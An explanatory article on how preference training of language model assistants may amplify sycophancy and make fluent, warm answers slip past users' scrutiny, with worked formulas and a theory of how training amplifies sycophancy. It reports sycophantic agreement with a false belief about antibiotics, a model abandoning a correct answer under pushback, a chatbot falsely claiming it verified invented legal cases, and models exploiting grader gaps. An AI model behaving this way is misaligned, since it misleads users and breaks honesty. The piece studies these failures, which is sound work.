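# How training language model assistants to be useful may weaken people's scrutiny of what they say

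## What is the concern, and how are assistants trained to be useful?

Language model assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Developers train them in stages, some of which steer the model towards answers that people prefer. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposed that this training has a side effect, because the qualities that make an assistant useful may also let its answers bypass the scrutiny that people normally give to what others tell them. The paper is a theoretical argument that draws on existing studies, and researchers have so far mostly tested only parts of the idea.

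In an invented but ordinary case, a woman with a heavy cold tells an assistant that she has antibiotics left over from last winter. She writes that antibiotics clear up a cold faster and asks whether to take them two or three times a day. Antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds, but the assistant sympathizes, agrees that starting early is sensible, recommends three times a day with food and wishes her a quick recovery. The answer is clear and kind and fits what she already believed, so she takes the tablets without looking anything up.

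In an audit cited by Kubsch (2026) in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, physicians judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. The antibiotics reply is also an example of sycophancy, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. The woman's question assumed that antibiotics work on colds. Sycophancy can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, count how often this happens after the user objects, for instance with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake".

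The concern rests on three claims: people reward traits such as fluency, confidence, warmth and agreement in an answer, training on people's judgements strengthens those traits in the model, and the traits lead people to check answers less than they should. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, people might enjoy warm answers but check them just as carefully. Fluency might also come almost entirely from the text a model first learned from, in which case training on people's judgements would contribute little to the problem, even if fluent answers do make readers check less.

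This can happen without anyone intending it, because annotators are doing their jobs when they pick the answers they find more helpful, as are the engineers who train the model on those choices. Maynard sets aside deliberate manipulation and distinguishes his hypothesis from the familiar complaint that models make things up. He argues that even a perfectly accurate assistant could pose a risk, because the habit of accepting its answers would carry over to subjects where the answers are worse. He calls the traits he has in mind "honest non-signals" because they are real but do not carry the information that they carry in a person. He also grants that getting past people's scrutiny can be harmless or even useful, as when someone who cannot afford a lawyer receives sound legal information. A finding that people check less therefore does not by itself show that they end up worse informed.

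### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, points out that a base model continues text rather than answering anyone. Given a question about antibiotics, it may well produce four more questions about antibiotics, since pages of questions are common on the web.

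The standard account of how to turn a base model into an assistant comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors working as annotators, people paid to write, compare or rate answers. The annotators first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from a set of about 13,000 prompts. Developers call this step supervised fine-tuning.

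Next, annotators ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. They had instructions to consider whether an answer was truthful and whether it could do harm, but when these aims conflicted with helpfulness to the user, Ouyang and colleagues gave helpfulness priority during training. They reversed that order for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

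The same paper acknowledges that the annotators did not write the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Feedback from the person who asked, such as a thumbs-up, avoids this problem, but people often ask because they do not know the answer, so they may not be able to tell whether a reply is correct. An annotator with nothing at stake could take the time to look up antibiotics and colds. The woman with the cold has much more reason to care about the answer, but her thumbs-up would record only that the reply pleased her.

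### How preferences become a score

Annotators cannot read every answer a model produces in training, so developers build a stand-in for them. A reward model is a language model that they have altered to put out a single number for a prompt and an answer, a prediction of how much people would like that answer. To fit the numbers to the comparisons, they use a formula named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. In words, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, and it climbs from 0 towards 1 as A pulls ahead:

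P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose A is the warm reply about antibiotics and B is a curt one telling the woman that the tablets will do nothing for her cold. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose the warm reply about 73 per cent of the time.

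To fit the reward model, developers start with the annotators' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. For each comparison, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the warm reply and 1.31 if she picked the curt one. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty. If 73 of 100 annotators preferred the warm reply, the best-fitting scores would put it about one point ahead. The formula has no separate term for truth, so accuracy, like tone, raises an answer's score only to the extent that it makes annotators choose that answer.

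The scores do capture some shared preferences. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on annotators whose comparisons they had left out of training. The models predicted these annotators' choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the annotators whose comparisons they were trained on. That is close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other.

In the last step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards the kinds of answer that scored well. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it is the best-known form of preference training, the general term for training a model towards answers that people, or a model imitating them, prefer. It needs a brake. The reward model only approximates human judgement,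 and a model that pursues its scores far enough can find answers that score well without being any good. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. Shapira and colleagues write the goal as follows:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the trained model would answer exactly as the starting model does, and it grows as their answers diverge. The number β controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. When β is large, the penalty is weak and training moves the model far from its starting point to increase reward, so optimisation pressure is strong. (Ouyang and colleagues define β the opposite way, so a large value keeps the model close to its starting point.) Shapira and colleagues derive from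 this objective the conditions under which training amplifies agreement with false beliefs.

Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons between the largest versions, and they preferred even a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. This counts against the simple view that models win approval at the expense of truth. But the main measure of success was annotators' preference, the same kind of judgement that had supplied the reward in training, so any trait that annotators liked would count as an improvement, whatever their reason for liking it.

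### How developers combine the methods now

Developers have since replaced many parts of this recipe. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. With AI feedback, another language model compares or grades the answers in place of the annotators. With rewards from checkable answers, a program tests whether the sum is right or the code runs, so the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer.

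Checkable rewards have become the dominant method for reasoning tasks, according to *PaperGym* (2026), but most conversation and advice can't be checked this way, and developers mix the methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a typical sequence of demonstrations, then preference training with DPO, then reinforcement learning that uses checkable answers for mathematics and code and a language model as judge for general chat. In a version with seven billion parameters, adding DPO raised the average score across ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7 without reinforcement learning and from 71.9 to 74.1 with it, though each figure comes from a single run.

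Hardly any of the preferences in that sequence came from a person comparing two answers. Blank and colleagues report that, for 125,000 of the pairs used to train the small chat version of the model, the developers labelled a large model's answer as preferred and a much smaller model's answer as rejected. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from the output of 23 open models.

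*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in the same direction. Its developers use simple rules to check answers where they can. For everything else, they dropped the conventional reward model, which gives a single score. Instead, the network that writes the answers also grades them against written criteria, using only a small set of human annotations. They train more than ten specialist models, then teach a single model to match them all. Preference data is also still used at the commercial frontier. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists it among the material for reinforcement learning.

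Human taste now shapes many models only indirectly, through the people who write the grading criteria and through judge models that have probably absorbed human preferences from their own training. This complicates the claim that people reward certain traits, because experiments on annotators' likes and dislikes apply to these models only if the judges share those preferences. A written list of criteria also does not guarantee that the grader attends to substance. *PaperGym* notes that a model in training can exploit whatever the grader overlooks.

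### How people decide whom to believe

Whether any of these traits could weaken scrutiny depends on how people scrutinise one another. Much of what people know comes from testimony, which is information they accept from others without checking it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much to trust it. John Locke held that other people's opinions add nothing to our knowledge, even when they are true, but Thomas Reid held that we are entitled to believe what others tell us.

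Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, claim that people have a set of mental processes, called epistemic vigilance, for judging whether to believe a speaker and a message. This vigilance is compatible with trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people stroll among strangers without fear of collision because everyone pays a little attention to everyone else, mostly without noticing, and looks harder when someone nearby behaves oddly.

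Some experiments suggested that people automatically believe what they are told and correct it afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught people invented facts about Hopi words, told them at once which were false, and distracted some of them at that moment. The distracted participants later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the meaning of a Hopi word did not matter to the participants, so checking was not worth the effort. When another team repeated the design with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. People who ask an assistant a real question also have a reason to check the answer, so the hypothesis that training assistants to be useful weakens scrutiny has to explain why they would not.

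When people decide whether to believe a speaker, they weigh her competence and goodwill, meaning whether she knows the subject and whether she intends to share what she knows. Both vary with the subject and the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one may trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging each case on its merits takes effort, so people often fall back on general impressions, which form quickly. In one study that Sperber and colleagues cite, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as others did with unlimited time.

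People weigh how well a message fits what they already believe. A rough check takes little extra effort, because understanding a sentence already brings some related beliefs to mind. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, the two don't fit together, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your own belief. When a message agrees with what you believe, you don't have to choose.

All three considerations favoured the reply about antibiotics. Its fluency and assurance suggested competence, its warmth suggested goodwill, and its content matched what the woman already thought. The hypothesis is initially plausible because the traits people are said to reward closely match the things they check. This match is not yet evidence that anyone checks less, and the theory of vigilance is itself a synthesis offered as a programme for further research.

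### Calibrated models and calibrated listeners

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Model calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence, about eighty are correct. Calibrated trust is a listener's trust that rises and falls with the evidence that a source is reliable. A developer can improve one without affecting the other. Readers may skip a model's accurate statements of uncertainty, and even a badly overconfident model does little harm to someone who checks its answers.

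Kubsch describes the listener's role as scrutinizing a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be. Too little scrutiny lets errors through, and too much means redoing work the assistant did properly. He judges calibration by how the listener uses the evidence she has, whatever the outcome. A listener who believes an answer because it sounded confident is badly calibrated even if the answer is correct. She can be well calibrated and still believe a false claim, if her own knowledge gave her no reason to doubt it.

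By that standard, the woman with the cold trusted the assistant too easily if its friendly tone persuaded her. But if she accepted the reply because it agreed with what she sincerely believed about antibiotics, she may have been as careful as her knowledge allowed, even though the assistant's agreement left her worse off than a correction would have.

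## Why might a helpful answer escape a listener's checks?

A cue can guide trust only while it reliably accompanies the thing it stands for. Biologists explain how that link holds, even between enemies, by how hard the cue is to produce. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who helped develop the theory of epistemic vigilance, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit careers organisation. Some gazelles leap on the spot when wild dogs approach. The dogs can rely on this as a sign that a gazelle is fit and would probably outrun them, because a sick, old or injured gazelle can't leap that way. By contrast, any chick in a nest can shout, so the mother can't tell from the shouting which chick most needs food.

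Fluent speech about a difficult subject is some evidence that the speaker understands it, because people who don't understand the subject find it hard to speak that way. In *On trusting chatbots*, P.D. Magnus (2025) distinguishes the ability to talk like a physicist from the ability to do physics. In people the two usually go together, since anyone who learns the talk also picks up some physics. A few people learn only the talk, so fluency was never a perfect cue.

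Maynard proposes that language models break the link between seeming trustworthy and being reliable. A model writes fluently on any subject, whether what it says is true or invented. Being helpful takes a person time and attention, and a person with nothing to gain from misleading you deserves more trust than one who has. A model really is helpful and has no stake in whether you believe it. But it shows these traits with almost no effort, so they don't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals". He adds that people check a message for reasons to doubt it and provisionally accept it if they find none. The Trojan horse in his title refers to how these visible traits can lead people to relax their scrutiny without any hidden deception.

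People already ignore many claims that are easy to make, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. Maynard gives three reasons why an assistant's answers might not be ignored in the same way. They look as if they took effort, the assistant has no commission to earn or election to win, and each answer responds to the particular question, which would be a sign of care from a person. The first reason is the weakest, because anyone who has watched an assistant fill a page in seconds has seen how little effort it took. Maynard would reply that knowing this may not help, because he expects people to know they are using software and still react to its warmth and competence as they would to a person's.

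### What fluency should do to a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where the mistake would lie. Suppose a stranger offers to answer your question about a medicine, and before he speaks you think it 50 per cent likely that he knows the subject. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people who know it speak about it fluently, and 20 per cent of those who don't. He turns out to be fluent:

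P(knows, given fluent) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If you start with even odds that a speaker knows the subject, hearing them speak fluently should raise your belief that they do to 80 per cent. Fluency is four times as common among people who know the subject as among those who don't, and this likelihood ratio raises the odds to four to one.

Now take an assistant that answers half of such questions correctly and writes fluently 99 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is one:

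P(right, given fluent) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.5

The belief should stay at 50 per cent, and it will if the listener ignores the fluency. If she applies the human ratio of four, she will be 80 per cent sure of answers that are right half the time. The hypothesis therefore depends on how listeners interpret fluency as well as on how models behave. The size of the error also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the human ratio raises her confidence to 94 per cent, so she is overconfident by 14 points instead of 30.

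The same arithmetic applies to agreement. Suppose you are 50 per cent sure of something and ask a friend who judges such matters for herself and is right 80 per cent of the time. She will agree with you in 80 per cent of cases where you are right and 20 per cent where you are wrong, so her agreement should also make you 80 per cent sure. An assistant that agrees with everyone will agree whether you are right or wrong, so its agreement should leave you at 50 per cent. If the woman with the cold counted its reply as a second opinion, she was mistaken, because it only repeated her own.

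Training a model to please could make a cue such as warmth misleading, which is worse than making it uninformative. A correct answer can win an annotator's approval by being correct, but a wrong one has to win it some other way, perhaps by being warm. Suppose that training on such approvals produced a model that is warm in 90 per cent of its wrong answers and 60 per cent of its right ones. The likelihood ratio for warmth would fall to two thirds, so a listener who was 50 per cent confident in an answer should lower her confidence to 40 per cent when she notices that it is warm. She could safely ignore an uninformative cue, which is the only kind Maynard's term describes, but if she ignored this one she would stay at 50 per cent and trust the answer too much.

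Real models do not all have a ratio of one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) compared the words five commercial models used to express confidence or doubt with whether their answers were correct. In some cases the wording matched correctness perfectly, and in others confident wording accompanied wrong answers. This makes the listener's task harder than the hypothesis implies, because the same phrase can be informative from one assistant and misleading from another.

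### Four ways past the checks

Maynard suggests four mechanisms that could work together, and does not claim that the list is complete. One is ease of reading. People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to process, and a study he cites found this even when they knew something that contradicted the statement. Unlike the inference in the Bayes example, this effect comes from the sentence itself, and the listener need not think about the speaker at all. Maynard reports that the effect survives explicit warnings, although the title of the study he cites for this says that warnings reduce it. That research made statements easier to process by repeating them, so it does not directly show whether well-written prose has the same effect.

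Listeners may also check a model's answers less because it seems warm and competent, though it has nothing at stake. A person who shows concern gives up attention that could go elsewhere and can be hurt or exploited. A competent person also has limits and often admits them. When a doctor says that a problem is outside her specialty and recommends a cardiologist, her admission is a reason to trust her on the rest. According to Maynard, models have no built-in equivalent and answer with the same assurance where their training data was thin. A March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, described by Ulmer and colleagues, is consistent with this. When given snippets of news articles to identify, ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, hedged in 7.5 per cent of its answers and never declined to answer. Developers have since replaced that version, and the range that Ulmer and colleagues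 found across models suggests that false assurance is not a fixed property of the technology.

People can also hand over the checking itself by asking an assistant whether an argument is good or whether to trust a source. Magnus recounts how, in 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. It replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. The cases did not exist, and a judge fined two lawyers for citing them. Asking a second assistant to check the first may catch some mistakes, but Kubsch points out that every such check produces another answer that somebody has to accept or question. If nobody evaluates the last answer, people are still relying on an unchecked claim.

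The remaining mechanism is sycophancy. Vigilant listeners watch for signs that a speaker is shaping a message to please them. A flatterer usually has a purpose that listeners can detect. Maynard argues that a model that agrees because of its training has no strategy to reveal, so listeners may not see the signs they would catch in a person.

In *Honest Non-Signals*, Mishra (2026) describes showing Claude an altered version of a well-known optical illusion. In the original, two equal circles look different in size. In his version one circle really was larger, and Claude said so. When he asked whether this wasn't the familiar illusion, it apologised and told him that the circles were the same size. A person who backs down like this has usually reconsidered or spotted an error, but Mishra attributes the model's retreat to the pattern of challenge and apology in the text it learned from. He has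 noticed people repeating such apologies as if they had caught the assistant in a mistake. This is a single anecdote about how the model behaved, not evidence of how listeners generally respond. It does show that deference, like fluency, can be no guide to whether an answer is right, so a user who tests an answer by pushing back may learn nothing from the result.

### How this differs from older explanations

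Researchers have known for decades about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendations without verifying them, even when verifying would be easy. It occurs in aviation and medicine, among operators who know that a machine is advising them. Maynard hypothesizes a different problem, in which an assistant's manner triggers the kind of trust that people extend to one another, so users trust it before they consider checking what it says.

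The two explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour, because in both cases the person accepts a wrong answer. A developer could test them by changing an assistant's manner while keeping the content the same. If people check a curt, impersonal version just as rarely as a warm one, automation bias is enough to explain the neglect. The assistant's manner is part of the explanation if they check the curt version more.

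Automation researchers mostly study whether someone should rely on a system for a decision, given how reliable it is overall. Kubsch is concerned instead with whether a person adds a claim to her own knowledge, which she has to judge one claim at a time. Mistakes she accepts this way also build up, because she will use what she now believes to judge the next answer.

In 1994, Friestad and Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in consumer research. According to the model, people gradually learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and become more critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. This helps to explain why advertising works less well than advertisers hope. Maynard suspects that assistants seldom trigger this knowledge, because people go to them for help and the assistants show no motive of their own and use none of the familiar tactics of a sales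 pitch.

### Are people really so easy to get past?

Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We*, reviewed evidence from psychology and social science and concluded that people are not strongly gullible, because their vigilance generally works well. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave an evolutionary reason. Communication lasts only if it benefits listeners on average as well as speakers, because listeners who were easy to exploit would have evolved to stop listening. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a human who points to show them where something is. People accept far more information from others, and Mercier argues that they can do so safely because they check it.

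He also disputes the idea that people believe whatever they are told when they are tired or distracted. He says they mostly stop changing their minds. During the Korean War, captors starved prisoners, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours, and almost none converted. This seems to be direct evidence against Maynard's view that people accept claims by default, but the prisoners were resisting claims that clashed with their beliefs and came from people they had good reason to distrust. People often consult an assistant because they have no answer of their own, so its reply may not contradict anything they believe.

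Mercier's explanation of why mass persuasion fails also implies that an assistant should change more minds than an advertisement does. People who see an advertisement know little about the advertiser's competence, suspect a conflict of interest and get no argument of any length. An assistant can argue for as long as the user likes, answer objections and show no obvious conflict of interest. If assistants do change more minds, that need not mean that vigilance has failed. In the experiments Mercier describes, people who had got a logic puzzle wrong readily changed their minds when someone gave them a sound argument, which is how vigilance should work. A study that finds assistants persuasive therefore doesn't show that they get past people's checks unless it also finds that people accept bad arguments about as readily as good ones.

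Kubsch accepts Mercier's account of people but denies that it applies to machines. A confident human speaker stakes her reputation, has interests that others can weigh, and faces consequences if the claim turns out to be false. In experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers persuade more at first but lose credibility once they prove wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged holds up better. Kubsch argues that training a model towards what readers prefer reproduces the confident manner without the accountability that made it informative. People's vigilance still works, but the cues it relies on no longer indicate what they used to.

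The assistant's sources are also hard to trace. A listener can follow a human claim back to whoever first made it, but a model draws on more texts than it can identify. Citations help somewhat, but an invented reference looks just like a real one. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without grounding in the literature; 44.5 per cent of the proposals' references were fabricated.

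This reply deals with how people judge a source. People can still check the content of a claim, which Mercier considers the most basic defence, and this works on a machine's claims as well as on a person's. Kubsch uses the example of a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the assistant says that each bounce uses up some energy, a student who knows that energy can't vanish will reject the answer. If it instead says that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the rising ball and so dissipates some of its energy, that is also wrong, because the ball regains on the way down the kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up. But this answer goes beyond the everyday ideas that the question brought to mind, so the student can't quickly tell whether it fits or contradicts them. In such cases, impressive terminology can persuade the student,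 unless they are disposed to leave the question open. On this account, the way a claim is expressed matters most when the listener can't immediately confirm or refute it, which is a narrower claim than that fluency gets past vigilance in general.

The check on content also fails when a false claim matches a false belief, as it did for the woman with the cold. Mercier attributes this to the listener's earlier mistake, not to communication. Yet he also thinks the main problem today is that people reject accurate information, and notes that those who hold false beliefs about vaccines or elections have all heard the correct version somewhere. An assistant that tells people what they already think doesn't even present them with the correct version.

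### Can people learn to discount the cues?

Maynard raises the possibility that the problem will fade. Much of people's vigilance is learned rather than inherited, so it could adapt to machines faster than evolution would allow, just as people learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century. Kubsch describes what such learning might look like. Nearly everyone takes a confident, well-ordered answer as a sign of competence, but people can also learn to see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of care and to be suspicious of unvarying confidence. Even then, he notes, they tend to prefer the confident source until it is found to be wrong.

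Many errors never come to light. A cold clears up in about a week with or without antibiotics, so someone who takes them on an assistant's advice may well conclude that the advice was right. Testing an assistant on familiar topics is also a poorer guide to its reliability on other topics than testing a person would be. Magnus found that a 2023 version of ChatGPT could give a good account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then a badly wrong one of a related thesis that only a handful of papers mention. Assistants that can look up sources may do better on obscure topics. But developers keep changing their models, as Magnus also points out, so the answers a user has checked may have come from a system that no longer exists.

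Magnus also recalls the early alarm about Wikipedia, when critics asked how anyone could believe an article without knowing who wrote it. Readers mostly stopped worrying without answering that question. But Wikipedia also changed its policies in ways that made misinformation harder to introduce, so the precedent is reassuring partly because Wikipedia became more reliable.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that even brief instruction can help. The researchers warned participants that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to manipulate. In a second study, some participants also learned which side the model had been instructed to argue for. These warnings counter the idea that an assistant is disinterested, and so give people what they need according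 to the persuasion knowledge model. But the experiment tested political persuasion rather than ordinary help, and warning people that a model may have an agenda does not teach them to discount its fluency when it is only trying to help.

But companies do have interests, as Maynard acknowledges in passing. They want people to keep using their products, and users know it. This weakens his claim that assistants appear disinterested, though perhaps only a little. A car buyer knows to doubt what the dealer says in favour of the car, because the dealer wants to sell it. The company behind the assistant gains nothing in particular if the woman takes her antibiotics, but it does gain if she enjoys the conversation and comes back. She therefore has reason to doubt the statements she likes best, which are the ones people find hard to suspect.

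### When is it sensible not to check?

Accepting an answer unchecked is often the right decision. Kubsch describes a physicist who used an assistant to finish in two weeks a calculation that would have taken him months alone. He checked the steps he knew enough to doubt and accepted the rest. If he had checked everything, he would have saved no time. Most people can't check answers this way, so if they never trusted the assistant, they would have to go without its help.

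Misplaced trust does harm when it leads a listener to skip a check worth making. Suppose that checking an answer takes ten minutes and always reveals a mistake, and that an undetected mistake wastes half an hour. If the answer has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, skipping the check wastes 15 minutes on average, so the listener should check. But if she gives fluency too much weight and becomes 80 per cent confident that the answer is right, as in the Bayes example, she will expect to lose only six minutes and will skip the check. If the assistant is wrong only once in 20 times, the expected loss is a minute and a half. She should then skip the check anyway, so misjudging the fluency does no harm.

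The hypothesis could be true and hardly matter for everyday questions that an assistant nearly always gets right. The harm comes when errors are fairly common or serious, as they can be with medicines. Maynard answers that the habit carries over from easy questions to hard ones, but this is an assumption about people's behavior that still needs a direct test. He expects the effect to weaken when people know the stakes are high, and speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed than others.

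## How can rewarding approval produce traits nobody asked for?

Shapira and colleagues explain how training on people's judgements could produce an assistant that agrees with false beliefs, even though no developer sets out to build one. Their argument starts from the usual training objective, in which a penalty weighted by 1/β limits how far the model moves from its starting point, the base policy. For each prompt, the base policy assigns a probability to every possible answer.

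### How training reweights answers

To see what this objective selects, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The move gains the difference between their scores. It also changes the penalty, and it costs more the further the receiving answer already stands above its starting probability. Training has found the best trade-off when no such move would pay, which happens when the following quantity is the same for every answer y:

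r(y) − (1/β) × log(trained probability of y / base probability of y)

Solving for the trained probability gives:

trained probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, exp(βr), that rises with the answer's score. Dividing by Z, the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger β means stronger optimisation pressure and makes the weight favour the top-scoring answers more.

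Suppose that 20 per cent of the base policy's answers to the woman with the cold agree that antibiotics will help, that the rest correct her, and that the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher. A gap of that size means that annotators would choose the agreeing answer about 62 per cent of the time. With β = 2, an agreeing answer has exp(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 times the weight of a correcting one:

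share that agree = (0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.40

A mild preference has doubled the rate of agreement. The rate is 65 per cent with β = 4 and 97 per cent with β = 10.

The same reasoning works for any trait that someone can measure in an answer, such as its warmth or its length. Let g be the amount of the trait. Its average in the trained model is the average of g × exp(βr) over the base policy's answers, divided by Z. Subtracting the average of g in the base policy leaves:

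change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, a trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight exp(βr) under the base policy. In the antibiotics example, the covariance is 0.275 and Z is 1.344, and dividing the first by the second gives the same rise of 20 percentage points.

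The theorem doesn't require annotators to like the trait. Suppose they care only about thoroughness. Half of the base policy's answers are thorough, and these score one point higher than the brief ones. Thorough answers are warm 60 per cent of the time and brief ones 40 per cent, so half of all answers start out warm. With β = 2, training raises the share of thorough answers to 88 per cent and the share of warm ones to 58 per cent. Rewarding thoroughness can't raise the share of warm answers above 60 per cent, the rate among thorough answers, but rewarding warmth directly could.

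The size of the change also depends on how varied the base policy's answers are. If only 1 per cent of them agree with the false belief, β = 2 raises agreement to 2.7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training effectively does not amplify agreement when the base policy is confident in the correct answer, whatever the user thinks. This holds only for moderate values of β, since β = 10 would raise the same 1 per cent to 60 per cent. Preference training also can add little to a trait that nearly every answer already has. If the base policy writes fluently 99 per cent of the time, most of the assistant's fluency must come from earlier training.

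When β is small, the change in a trait is roughly β times the covariance between the trait and the score. Whether agreement rises or falls then depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers score higher on average. When β is larger, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 per cent of correcting answers score 0 and the other 1 per cent score 3. Agreement then rises from 20 per cent to 36 per cent at β = 1, but falls to 27 per cent at β = 2 and 6 per cent at β = 3, as the high-scoring corrections come to make up most of the answers. The reverse can happen if the rare top scorers are agreeing answers. A developer who finds that light training makes a model less sycophantic therefore can't assume that heavier training will do the same.

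### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training by drawing N answers, scoring them all and keeping the best. In the antibiotics example, where agreement always scores higher, the best of four answers agrees with the woman unless all four correct her:

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

The best of 16 agrees with her 97 per cent of the time. The general result of Shapira and colleagues for this method resembles the one for training:

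change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

An answer's rank, U, is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does. A larger N makes top-ranked answers more likely to be chosen, so the trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among them.

Picking the best of four answers depends only on how their scores rank, so even a tiny preference can have a large effect. If agreeing answers scored 0.05 higher instead of 0.5, the chosen answer would still agree 59 per cent of the time, while training with β = 2 would raise agreement only to 22 per cent. In practice the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, so a small average gap would affect the ranking less than it does here.

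### From annotators' choices to the scores

Optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement that is already in the reward model's scores. The reward tilt is the amount by which the model scores agreement with a false belief above correction, and the model learns it from annotators' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it, because comparing two answers of the same type doesn't show which type annotators prefer.

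For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that annotators choose it to the probability that they don't. The log-odds are zero if annotators split evenly and positive if they prefer the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair statistic is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce annotators' choices exactly and the reward model has unlimited comparisons to learn from, this statistic equals the reward tilt.

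Agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose it wins 60 per cent of the time on nine mixed pairs in ten. On the tenth, the agreeing reply also tells the woman to double the dose, and annotators choose it only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative:

0.9 × log(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × log(0.01/0.99) = 0.365 − 0.460 ≈ −0.09

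A near-unanimous rejection implies a very large difference in scores, which here outweighs many mild preferences. Very light training would therefore make agreement slightly less common.

This protection weakens as optimisation pressure increases. If every correcting answer scores zero and 20 per cent of the base policy's answers agree, the reweighting formula gives 25 per cent agreement at β = 1, because training has nearly eliminated the dangerous replies and the remaining agreeing ones score higher than the corrections. If the highest-scoring of four answers were chosen each time, it would agree 55 per cent of the time. The mixed-pair statistic predicts the direction of change reliably only when optimisation pressure is weak.

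Real preferences may also not fit any consistent set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is 0.32 but the fitted reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower on average. They also prove that this can't happen when the statistic is large enough. If annotators choose the agreeing answer between 10 and 90 per cent of the time on every mixed pair, and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, then any value above 0.22 guarantees that the model scores agreement higher on average.

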